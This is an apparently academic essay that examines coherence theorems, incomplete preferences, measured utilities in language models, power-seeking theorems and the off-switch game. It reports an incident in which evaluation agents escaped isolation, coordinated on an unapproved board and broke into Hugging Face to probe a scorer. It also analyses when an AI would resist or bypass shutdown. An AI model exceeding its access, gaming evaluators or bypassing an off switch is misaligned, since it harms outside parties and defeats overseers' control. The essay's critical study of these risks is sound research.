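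The reply is mathematically correct, but it assumes something about which features of the world count. There are reasons to assume this for some machines. For example, training that rewards results tends to remove policies that waste effort going round in circles. This is evidence about how developers train machines, and it could have turned out otherwise.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* offers another defence of the link between utility and goals. It argues that when it is a good idea to model something as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is modelling it. Every object maximises the utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the object actually causes and 0 to anything else, but we rarely gain anything by modelling a stone or a twitching robot this way, since we have to know the behaviour before we can write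 down the function. On this view, the useful evidence is that a simple utility function predicts a machine's behaviour in new situations, which no theorem guarantees.

### Preferences with gaps

Completeness is a stronger assumption than it looks, because an agent can lack a strict preference between two options without being indifferent, even though it has to do something when it faces them. Thornley illustrates this with a Fabergé egg, A, and a long-lost wedding album, B. Someone may prefer neither to the other. Adding a dollar to the egg gives A+, which this person prefers to A. If they were indifferent between A and B, they would also prefer A+ to B. Yet they may still have no preference between A+ and B. They then have what Thornley calls a preferential gap between the egg and the album, and their preferences are incomplete.

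No single utility function represents such an agent. The agent has no preference between A and B, or between A+ and B, so the function would have to set u(A) = u(B) = u(A+). But the agent prefers A+ to A, so u(A+) must be greater than u(A).

A set of utility functions can represent these preferences instead. Let one function assign 5 to the egg (A), 5.1 to the egg with a dollar (A+), and 3 to the album (B), and let another assign 5, 5.1 and 8. If the agent prefers one option to another exactly when both functions assign it a higher value, it prefers A+ to A and has no preference between B and either of them. The theorem's result therefore holds in a weaker form, with several utility functions in place of one.

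In the money pump against incompleteness, an agent starts with A+. It can swap A+ for B, since it doesn't prefer A+ to B, and then swap B for A, since it doesn't prefer B to A. It ends up with A, a dollar worse off than when it started. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump of this type in 1997, and Johan Gustafsson discusses it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the axioms as requirements of rationality.

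Thornley replies that the agent's preferences permit these swaps but do not require them. The agent can follow the rule of never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. After swapping A+ for B, it has turned down A+, so it won't accept A. It ends up with A+ or B, and neither is a sure loss.

Thornley argues that the rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule could force it to act against its preferences only if Y were worse than X, so that the rule forbids Y, and Z were worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would also be worse than X. Both remaining options would then be worse than X, so an agent that looked ahead would have kept X.

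A defender of money pumps can object that Thornley's rule makes the agent's choice depend on an option that is no longer available. Two agents with the same preferences could face the same choice between A and B, and only the one that had once turned down A+ would have to refuse A. Some philosophers think that rational choice should depend only on what an agent can still get. If they are right, the rule is a poor one for a rational agent. But the story is a forecast of how machines will behave, and a machine can remember what it turned down.

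Gustafsson also has money pumps for the other axioms, but Thornley points out that these assume completeness, so they need repair too if preferences can have gaps. An objector in the discussion of Thornley's essay thinks completeness is a reasonable assumption anyway, and asks for a concrete, non-silly case in which a powerful and economically useful system would have incomplete preferences. Thornley's argument shows that such a system could avoid sure losses, but doesn't show that anyone would build one.

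In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves several results based on the idea behind Thornley's rule. He first distinguishes money pumps that force an agent into a loss from those that only allow one. An agent avoids the forcing kind, at least when it faces no uncertainty, if its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The egg owner's preferences meet this condition, but the fruit trader's do not.

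To avoid losses of the other kind, Petersen's agent compares whole plans. Of the plans it now finds acceptable, it picks one that no other acceptable plan strictly dominated earlier. In the egg example, the agent rejects the plan "swap twice and end up with A" because "keep A+" is better. Petersen proves that this rule prevents sure losses for agents that reconsider their plans at every step and for agents that reason backwards from their final choices. The proofs also cover uncertainty, but for agents that reconsider at every step, they assume that an event's probability doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it.

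### Do the gaps close?

A rule that prevents losses might also make the gaps in an agent's preferences irrelevant, because after enough choices the agent might behave exactly like one with complete preferences. Petersen calls this the trammelling concern. He responds with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking, an observer can tell which it will reach. But both were acceptable when it set out, so its later behaviour doesn't show that it preferred one. Petersen also proves that for agents unaware of what choices lie ahead, the gaps never close entirely. They don't close at all if no new options appear, and if new options do appear, there is a permanent limit on how far they can close.

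A commenter on Petersen's article objects that this only moves the trammelling to the start, when the agent settles on a plan. The disagreement partly depends on what one wants to predict. An observer may be able to describe a single agent with one complete utility function after it has chosen a plan, but the agent's preferences don't determine in advance which plan it will choose, and adding a dollar to one option need not settle the choice.

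Wentworth and Lorell raise a more serious difficulty in *Why Not Subagents?*. Wentworth once thought incomplete preferences were harmless, and gave the example of an agent that keeps whichever pizza it has, mushroom or anchovy, and never trades one for the other. He later came to believe that such preferences lead to dominated strategies. Wentworth and Lorell picture the agent as a group of subagents, each with its own utility function, like the two functions for the egg and the album. The subagents would do better by making contracts with each other that fill in the missing preferences, so the whole agent would tend to commit itself to complete preferences or modify itself to have them.

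Petersen disputes the claim about dominated strategies and proves that an agent can avoid them without contracts. None of these results establishes whether a real machine would rewrite its preferences anyway, which depends on whether it can and what it expects to gain. Thornley is interested in the question because he wants to use preferential gaps to design an agent that lets people shut it down.

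### Would capable machines avoid exploitation?

Bales considers a version of the story about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI at least roughly comparable to humans across cognitive tasks. He finds fault with it at three points. His objection to the axioms concerns continuity. He doesn't object to completeness, because he suspects that the money pump for it succeeds when the aim is to model behaviour.

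An agent violates continuity if it prefers A to B and B to C but will not exchange B for a lottery between A and C, however small the chance of C. Given a further assumption about how finely its preferences vary, such an agent will pay a fixed amount, say a penny, to remove a risk of C, whether that risk is 10%, 0.1% or one in a billion. The agent gets something it wants for its penny, so it suffers no guaranteed loss, even though the trade looks foolish. Bales concludes that nobody has shown that agents must satisfy continuity to avoid exploitation. An AGI might reasonably violate continuity if it considered the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad.

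He also doubts that capable systems will be free of exploitable preferences. Companies compete fiercely, yet many boards decide by majority vote. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, then majorities prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. The board's preferences are cyclic, like the fruit trader's, but it may still prosper, perhaps because nobody can exploit it or because the benefits of voting outweigh the losses.

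Bales makes a similar argument about AGI. Immunity to money pumps helps only if someone knows the machine's preferences and can offer it trades that exploit them. It gives no protection against fraud, threats or a rival who understands the stock market better. Making the machine consistent also takes effort that could have gone into making it better at something else.

With a detailed enough description of the world, even acting as if one maximised expected utility is computationally intractable. A machine can use a coarser description or an approximation, so relaxing the idealisation of unlimited computation only weakens the conclusion. The machine might come close to maximising expected utility in the situations it meets most often, or where people are most likely to exploit it, and be inconsistent elsewhere.

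The twitching robot illustrates Bales's last objection. If any behaviour maximises some utility function, learning that an AGI will maximise expected utility doesn't help us predict what it will do. Prediction requires restrictions on the utility function, and these have to come from knowledge about AGI. Bales suggests that researchers might get them by studying current training methods, or by arguing that AGI will probably have fairly simple utility functions.

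Bales replaces the original argument with a more modest one, that the risk of exploitation will push AGI towards behaving like an expected-utility maximiser, though not necessarily very close to it. He says theorists should rely on fewer axioms or find other reasons to accept them, for example by keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption. They also need to say what sort of utility function they expect and why. If the function covers long periods and large areas and is hard to satisfy, he notes, one might be able to argue that the machine would seek resources and try to survive. That argument would depend mostly on the claim about goals, and Bales recommends using expected utility theory alongside other models, such as game theory and less formal accounts of goal-directedness.

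### Utilities measured in language models

The systems Omohundro had in mind didn't exist in 2008, but researchers can now test language models for consistent preferences. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed pairs of these to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

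They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has a normally distributed utility with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and each variance is a half, for example, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

Larger models gave more consistent answers. For the largest, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with 25% for choices made by coin toss. As models grew, the fitted utilities also predicted their choices better, and the utility of a lottery came closer to the average utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences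 were disturbing, such as those of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives.

Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in language models "in a meaningful sense". Some of the consistency they found depends on how they measured it. A model that always answers "A" chooses each outcome half the time once the results from both orders of the options are combined, so its bias towards a letter looks like indifference between outcomes. They also treat decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an indifferent agent has complete preferences too. An experimenter cannot distinguish indifference from a missing preference with a question that permits only two answers, and would have to improve one option slightly, as with the dollar and the egg.

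Another of their results does not fit well with the idea that models are becoming better maximisers. GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later followed a hyperbolic curve, and such curves fitted larger models' choices better. Suppose an agent divides the value of a sum by 1 + n if it arrives in n months. It prefers $1,000 now to $1,500 in a month, because the $1,500 is worth only $750 to it. But it values $1,500 in thirteen months at about $107 and $1,000 in twelve months at about $77, so it would pay a fee to exchange the $1,000 for the $1,500. If it applies the same curve afresh after a year, it will pay to switch back. A trader could use these two switches as a money pump, leaving the agent with the original $1,000 minus the fees.

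Later studies tested other kinds of consistency. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) notes that a language model gives every possible next token a score and converts the scores into probabilities. When the model must answer with a single token, this is exactly the conditional logit model from economics, in which the probability of choosing an option depends on its utility, so utilities can be read directly from the scores. This works for a single menu of options whatever the language model answers, much as Shah's construction works for any policy, so a test of consistency has to compare answers across menus.

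The models did well on that test, rarely producing cycles and respecting dominance between options that differed in average return and risk. But their coherence about economic content did not make them invariant to economically irrelevant features, which an agent whose utility depended only on money and risk would ignore.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numbers instead of choices. The models judged what a person with stated preferences would want, for instance how much that person would pay for an item. In examples with flights, apartments and hotels, the models' answers showed large and persistent departures from the best-fitting utility function. This doesn't directly contradict Mazeika and colleagues, because the models were judging someone else's preferences. But it suggests that models that choose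 consistently between pairs of outcomes may not be consistent when asked about value in other ways.

None of these tests distinguishes a utility function that represents a model's choices from one that drives its behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, designed an experiment that comes closer to doing so. They first replicated the earlier finding with seven newer models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 mini. Fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and topic.

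They then gave each model a writing task, such as an essay or a translation, and told it that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The model ranked this outcome high in one version and low in the other. Three other language models judged the writing without knowing which version it came from. If the fitted utilities worked as incentives, the highly ranked outcomes should have led to better writing.

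The models' work was not reliably better when it served an outcome they ranked highly. Across 8,400 comparisons, judges preferred that work 51.2% of the time with ties excluded (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). Explicitly urging the models to do well on the same tasks had a much larger effect, and the judges preferred that work 76.8% of the time. When the prompt tied success to a harmful cause, the writing was worse than when it named no cause, with a win rate of 40.5%. The models could therefore vary the quality of their work and respond to what the prompt attached to success, even though their own rankings made no reliable difference.

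The experiment does not completely rule out the story, because a model might not believe that a sponsor exists, or might do its best regardless of the prize. Fitted preferences may also affect some kinds of behaviour more than others. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their advice on donations and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. For these models, at least, a utility function can predict more than nine in ten choices between pairs of outcomes without predicting how hard the models work for the outcomes they choose.

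## Theorems on power-seeking

A well-known argument about advanced AI holds that the content of its utility function may hardly matter. A machine built to cure cancer and a machine built to make paperclips would both have a use for money and computers, and neither could finish its work if someone switched it off. Writers on AI safety call this idea instrumental convergence. Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual form in 2012. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because those things would help an agent achieve its goal for a wide range of goals and situations.

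Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's "so" joins two different claims, and that predictions of catastrophe need a stronger one:

- Goal Realization: certain things would help an agent achieve its goal, for a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue these things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

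An agent can have a use for something without pursuing it by every available means. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Several theorists have tried to strengthen the case for instrumental convergence with proofs, and most of them build on the model of Turner and colleagues.

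### Power as average success

Turner and colleagues start from a view in philosophy that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In a Markov decision process, a reward function R plays the part of a goal, and the optimal value V*(s, γ) is the highest expected discounted total that the agent can get from state s under R. They define the power of a state by averaging over a distribution D of reward functions:

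POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't affect that reward. The factor in front stops the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a machine can either switch itself off for good or enter a hub, from which it moves to A, B or C and stays there. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A machine that is off receives the reward of "off" for ever, so the power of "off" is the average of one draw, 1/2. From the hub, the machine can pick the best of three states, so the hub's power is the average of the highest of three draws, 3/4.

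These numbers depend on D. If D contains only the reward function that assigns 1 to being off and 0 to everything else, "off" has a power of 1 and the hub has a power of 0. Turner and colleagues shuffle the rewards to get a result that holds for every D.

### Counting permutations

A permutation rearranges a reward function's values among the states. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to "off", A, B and C in 24 ways. "Off" gets the 4 in six of them. In the other 18, a machine maximises its average reward by entering the hub.

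For the general proof, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by its visit distribution, which lists the discounted number of visits to each state. With γ = 0.9, a machine that switches itself off at once makes 1 visit to the starting state and 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9 to "off". A machine that goes through the hub to A makes 1 visit to the start, 0.9 to the hub and 8.1 to A. The policy's value is the sum of each entry multiplied by that state's reward. The set of visit distributions available from a state represents the agent's options there. One set "contains a copy" of another if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns the second set into a subset of the first.

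Two of the theorems, slightly simplified, are:

1. If the options at state s contain a copy of the options at state s′, then s has at least as much power as s′ for most distributions over reward functions.
2. If the options after action a contain a copy of the options after action a′, and the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these actions, then a is optimal at least as often as a′ for most reward functions.

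The proofs pair each order of rewards that favours "off" with one that favours the hub. For example, if "off" has the reward 4 and A has the reward 1, switching off is best, but swapping these two rewards makes the hub best. Different orders have different partners, so the orders that favour "off" can never outnumber those that favour the hub. In the example, swapping the reward of "off" with that of A, B or C gives three partners for each of the six orders that favour "off", which accounts for all 18 that favour the hub.

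The theorems hold at every discount rate, but only if the copy is exact. In the example it isn't, because "off" starts to give reward one step earlier than A, B or C. If the start and the hub give no reward, entering the hub is optimal only when γ times the best reward beyond it exceeds the reward of "off". This is true for 18 orders when γ = 0.9, 12 when γ = 0.7 and 6 when γ = 0.4. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that exact symmetries are hard to find. They also prove a separate theorem about average reward, which such delays don't affect, and derive the corollary about shutdown from that theorem.

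They also show that the optimal action does not always lead to more power. In an environment with the same numbers as their counterexample, one road leads to a fork with two final destinations, and another leads to a waiting room, where the agent can stay for ever or walk on to the same fork. With hardly any discounting, the waiting room has a power of 3/4 and the fork has 2/3. But the waiting room is the best choice only if it has the highest reward of the three places where the agent can settle, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise the agent should go straight to the fork, even though it has less power there.

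### Drawing the states differently

The count depends on what the modeller treats as a separate state. Suppose the machine can choose which of four messages to display when it halts. Shutdown is then a second hub that leads to four halted states. Seven distinct rewards can be assigned to the seven final states in 5,040 ways. The highest reward falls on a halted state in 2,880 of them and on A, B or C in 2,160. The shutdown branch now has a power of 4/5, more than the original hub's 3/4, and the theorems imply that the machine will tend to switch itself off.

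The mathematics gives no reason to prefer one drawing to the other. A designer would probably consider the message on the screen irrelevant and write a reward function that gives the same reward to all four halted states. But the count includes every shuffled version of that function, and in many of these the reward depends heavily on the message.

In the Pac-Man example of Turner and colleagues, the "game over" state shows the final position of the game, so there are many such states. They compare dying at once, which leads to one of these states, with the thousands of outcomes that remain possible if the player moves away from the ghost, including dying later in a different corner. They conclude that average-optimal policies tend to avoid dying *immediately*, which is weaker than a tendency to survive.

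### From a count to a forecast

In the story told about these theorems, machines fight to stay switched on and take what they need from people. Turner and colleagues openly present the part about taking from people as a guess. They "conjecture" that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents, and they write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why power-seeking policies disempower others. Turner went further in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, drawing on the theorems to say that if an AI system simply maximises some objective over outcomes, only a very small set of objectives would avoid catastrophe.

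Three words carry the story from the theorem to this conclusion, and each changes its meaning on the way.

In the theorem, "power" means an average of optimal values for a single agent with no others in its environment, whereas the story is about power over people. A machine can gain power in the theorem's sense by learning a language or charging its battery, without anyone losing anything.

In the corollary about shutdown, "most" means at least half of the permutations, whereas in the story it refers to the goals of machines that people might build.

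In the theorem, optimal policies "tend to" take an action if that action is optimal for most reward functions. In ordinary English, "tends to" can describe a disposition, as when a moth tends to fly towards light. The theorem's agents have no such disposition, because each has one reward function and does whatever is best under it. An agent whose reward function gives "off" the highest reward, 4, always switches itself off.

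In Knuuttila and Morgan's terms, the story concretizes "power" as control over people and recomposes the model by adding humans who compete with the agent.

### Thorstad's three challenges

Thorstad accepts the theorems but disputes their use as support for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In his first challenge, which he calls "premise shifting", he argues that the formal results most directly support the claim that a machine with dangerous goals would resist being switched off. This answers people who think we could simply switch it off, but it gives no reason to expect dangerous goals. A tendency to gain power in the technical sense gives no such reason either, since a machine whose goal is to benefit humanity or save the whales also does better with more options. Disempowering people might even reduce a machine's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

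A defender can answer that resistance to shutdown is bad enough, because people make mistakes when they build machines and would limit the damage by switching them off. This is a good reason to care about the corollary, but the theorem would then have the smaller role of showing that a danger with some other cause is hard to stop.

Thorstad's second challenge concerns what he calls threat durability. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Once inside, it can move from any state to any other in one step, and in each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the second theorem most reward functions favour going there. With 100 states in Dreamland and three final states outside it, the highest reward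 falls in Dreamland in 100 out of every 103 cases.

Thorstad sees two possible responses. One is to accept that agents would enter Dreamland, which means admitting that the danger has an easy technical fix. The other is to say that a sophisticated agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but this gives up the counting argument, which relies on treating every state as a separate place for a high reward.

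A better reply than either is that nobody would pay for a machine that stayed in Dreamland, so developers would keep changing the reward function until the machine did something useful elsewhere. Dreamland is no safeguard for the reward functions that remain. I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it depends on how developers behave, and once we take such facts into account, counting permutations no longer settles the question.

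The third challenge is what Thorstad calls the motivational inertness of involution, where an involution is a permutation that swaps pairs of states. An agent acts on its own values, and we learn little about it from what it would do with shuffled values. Someone might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but it doesn't follow that this person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder as options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour a crime, but makes a crime hardly any more likely. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) makes the related complaint that theorems that assume almost nothing about designers show, at most, that designers should use some judgement.

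Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this. They regard the count as a guide for someone with no other information, and they suspect that even well-meaning designers may struggle to find a reward function that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. Thorstad himself describes two cases in which designers missed their aim. One agent was supposed to minimise the number of visibly dry tomato plants and put a bucket over its head, and another learned to collect keys when its designers wanted it to open chests. Yet these errors do not look like random shuffles. Collecting keys is close to opening chests, and a theory of which errors are likely would have to explain why the agent learned something so close to what its designers wanted.

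Thorstad adds that such failures involve simple systems, and that more capable ones understand what people want. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. Its answer is weak evidence about behaviour, because stated preferences predicted effort poorly in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment.

### Turner's later assessment

Turner has since become a sharp critic of this work. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an early essay on the theory, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects mainly to how the essay treats reward.

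Turner (2024), in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, argues that a theorem about policies that are optimal for a reward function may not describe a network trained with that function. In commonly used training algorithms, reward controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. This shapes the network's behaviour, but the trained network need not represent reward or try to obtain it. Commenters replied that some systems, such as game-playing programs that search through future moves, do maximise reward directly. Turner disputes this for AlphaZero, a well-known program of this type.

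The same essay attacks arguments of the form "most functions have property X, so training will produce one with X". Most functions that fit a set of training data would do badly on new data, yet trained networks often do well on it. Turner lists both main papers on power-seeking as irrelevant counting arguments, and complains that people read too much into the English text beside the equations. This complaint is close to the distinction between a theorem and its narrative.

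Turner's essay sets aside systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous, so its optimism does not cover them. When a commenter asked about training a system for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, Turner agreed that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency may well produce agency.

### Agents that are not optimal

In an appendix, Turner and colleagues relax the assumption of optimality by defining power relative to the policies that an agent can actually find. In their environment with 10^(10^10) actions, going left leads to two places that are easy to find, while going right leads to one easy place and two that a random learner almost never finds. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an optimal agent has a power of 2/3 on the left and 3/4 on the right. An agent that can't find the two hidden places has 2/3 on the left but only 1/2 on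 the right, so relaxing the idealisation reverses which side gives more power.

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumptions that the agent is optimal and that it observes the full state of its environment. They assume instead that the decision procedure is retargetable, which roughly means that changing some parameter, such as the utility function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Their results cover agents that sample a few plans and take the best, agents that settle for anything good enough, agents that choose noisily, and even agents that minimise expected utility.

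The counting result thus holds for a much wider class of agents, but it is mostly a fact about the set of outcomes and is weak evidence about the agents' motives. Suppose the machine in the example chooses among "off", A, B and C with probabilities proportional to e^(reward/T), where a higher T means more noise. With T = 1 and a reward of 4 on "off", it ends up off 64% of the time, and as before 18 of the 24 orders make it more likely to end up somewhere else. With T = 2, the same reward leaves it off only 46% of the time, so *all* 24 orders make it more likely to end up somewhere else. The machine has become worse at pursuing its goals, yet it "avoids shutdown" more reliably, simply because three of the four final states are not "off". With four halted states, the bias would run the other way.

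### Trained agents and uncertain desires

*Power-Seeking Can Be Probable and Predictive for Trained Agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) adds training to the model. It replaces the set of all reward functions with the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the agent learns one of these goals and then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or avoid doing so. Under further simplifying assumptions, they prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown. The result still holds with training included, but under new conditions, most importantly that training leaves the agent's values in the new situation largely undetermined.

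In an invented example, the values of the three alternatives to shutdown are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If training has fixed the value of shutdown at 0.5, the agent prefers shutdown only when all three draws fall below 0.5, which has a probability of 0.5³, or about 13%. If training has fixed it at 0.9, the probability is 0.9³, or about 73%. Developers can therefore reverse the prediction if they can teach an agent to value shutdown in unfamiliar situations, and whether they can teach this is an empirical question.

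J. Dmitri Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* considers what a rational agent would probably choose if we were uncertain about its desires, instead of using permutations. It treats those desires as random, subject to a few constraints. Thorstad reports that this yields only a few biases: towards keeping options open, preserving the agent's current goals, and leaving less to chance. A general drive to acquire resources does not follow.

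These biases can also be small. Suppose an agent can have outcome W, outcome X, or a coin toss between Y and Z, and that its desires for the four outcomes are independent draws from the same normal distribution. The coin toss averages two draws, so its value is less often extreme, and it is the best option about 30% of the time, compared with 33% if there were no bias. Thorstad also reports Gallow's point that a bias towards preserving options is not a bias towards making them as secure as possible, so an agent may prefer to stay switched on without wanting to fortify the building that houses it.

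Tarsney (2025), in *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?*, uses a more abstract decision-theoretic framework than Markov decision processes. He finds some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may predict little, because one often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, a laboratory may give more power to an agent with one goal, and a newspaper to an agent with another. The claim predicts more for agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since almost total control is useful for almost any goal.

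### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described their behaviour in August 2026 in a *Brief independent investigation*. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and files on an unapproved board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR interprets their behaviour as mainly an attempt to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

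This partly fits the story about power-seeking, because the agents gained access that nobody had given them and, on METR's reading, did so as a means to something else. They went ahead despite the harm to an outside company, which counts against relying on a model's moral answers in conversation. But METR's account of the main motive does not involve survival or control over people. Information about a scorer is also too narrowly useful to be a good example of instrumental convergence, which concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose.

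The theorems add little to an explanation of the event. They describe a single agent, so they don't cover cooperation among hundreds, and they count over shuffled rewards, whereas one particular training process produced these agents. If that process often scored the agents on tasks, it could have taught them to investigate scorers without giving them a general interest in power. Agents with a general interest in power should also collect access and credentials during work that nobody scores, while agents that had only learned to investigate scorers should do so mainly when they expect a score.

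## The off-switch game

The agents in the theorems on power-seeking know their reward functions and are alone in their environment, so a person's wish to stop them doesn't affect what they do. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what a person wants but isn't sure what that is, and shows that it can have a reason to leave its off switch alone.

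### Why waiting pays

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. She knows U, which may be negative, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first. It can act at once, bypassing the switch, which yields U. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can announce its plan and wait, in which case the human either lets it act, for U, or switches it off, for 0. Both players receive the same payoff, because the robot aims to maximise the human's utility.

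A rational human, in this model, allows the action exactly when U is at least 0. Waiting then yields max(U, 0), the larger of U and 0. A robot that doesn't wait can expect E[U], the average value of U, if it acts, and 0 if it switches itself off, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same must hold on average, so

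E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

and waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better if the robot thinks that U could be positive and could also be negative.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, because the human stops the robot in the bad case. If the probability of the bad case were only 0.01, acting would be worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9. A confident robot still does best to wait, but it gains only 0.2 by waiting instead of 2.

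The result depends on the link between the human's decision and U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the human with lightning, which can also stop a robot but does so whether or not the action is good. If a random device let the robot proceed nine times out of ten, waiting for it would be worth 0.9 × 7 = 6.3, so the robot should act at once. They also point out that an agent in an ordinary MDP can ignore uncertainty about rewards, since it would behave identically if it replaced the possible reward functions with their average. This assumes the agent can't learn more about its reward, but the human at the switch gives the robot a way to learn.

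### What the story assumes

Retold as a story, the theorem becomes "a machine that is uncertain about its goal will let people switch it off". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an appropriate level of uncertainty about objectives leads to safer designs, and they suggest that the two players could represent humanity and all AI systems together. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, reports that Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's co-authors, regards the result as an important step towards "provably beneficial AI".

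Uncertainty alone doesn't produce the result. A machine that was unsure whether to collect stamps or coins, and had no interest in what people want, would gain nothing by asking anyone. The robot in the game waits because the modeller has already given it the aim of serving the human, and the game doesn't explain how to build a robot with that aim. To apply the theorem to a real machine, the story has to add several further claims, which the game makes true by definition:

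- The person at the switch knows whether the action is good and decides accordingly.
- The machine's prior, meaning the probabilities it starts with, is correct.
- Asking is free, and the answer arrives undistorted.
- The machine is still uncertain when somebody wants to switch it off.

Theorists can test some of these claims in the original game by changing a parameter, such as the human's error rate or the utility lost by asking. But they need a different game to study a robot that learns over many rounds or knows things the human doesn't.

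### Human error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car whose only passenger is a small child on the way to preschool. Giving the child a prominent off switch would be reckless, because a toddler could hardly judge whether something was wrong with the car's driving. In the numerical example, suppose that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

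0.9 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.1 × e × 20 = 9 − 11e

and acting is still worth 7, so acting is better once e exceeds 2/11, or about 18%. The result survives only under a new condition, that the human is reliable enough.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extend this calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of errors. They reformulate the game by treating an error-prone human as a rational player who sometimes has the opposite utility function. Only five quantities then matter: the probability p that the action is good, the average values G and B of good and bad actions (B is negative), and the human's error rates g and b in the two cases. Their proof gives

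value of waiting = p(1 − g)G + (1 − p)bB

although the theorem as printed has a slip in the last term. In the example, this comes to 9(1 − g) − 2b. A human who stops every bad action but also vetoes more than 22% of the good ones makes it better for the robot to act at once. A human who approves every good action never does, even if she approves every bad one too. This robot therefore has a reason to bypass an overcautious supervisor but not a careless one.

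Errors may also become rarer as the stakes rise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with a function π(U), the probability that the human allows an action worth U. If the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then

advantage of waiting = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(C)

where π′ is the slope of π and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting gains from the robot's uncertainty, provided that the human's decisions respond to U. It loses when she often overrules a robot that expects a lot from its choice.

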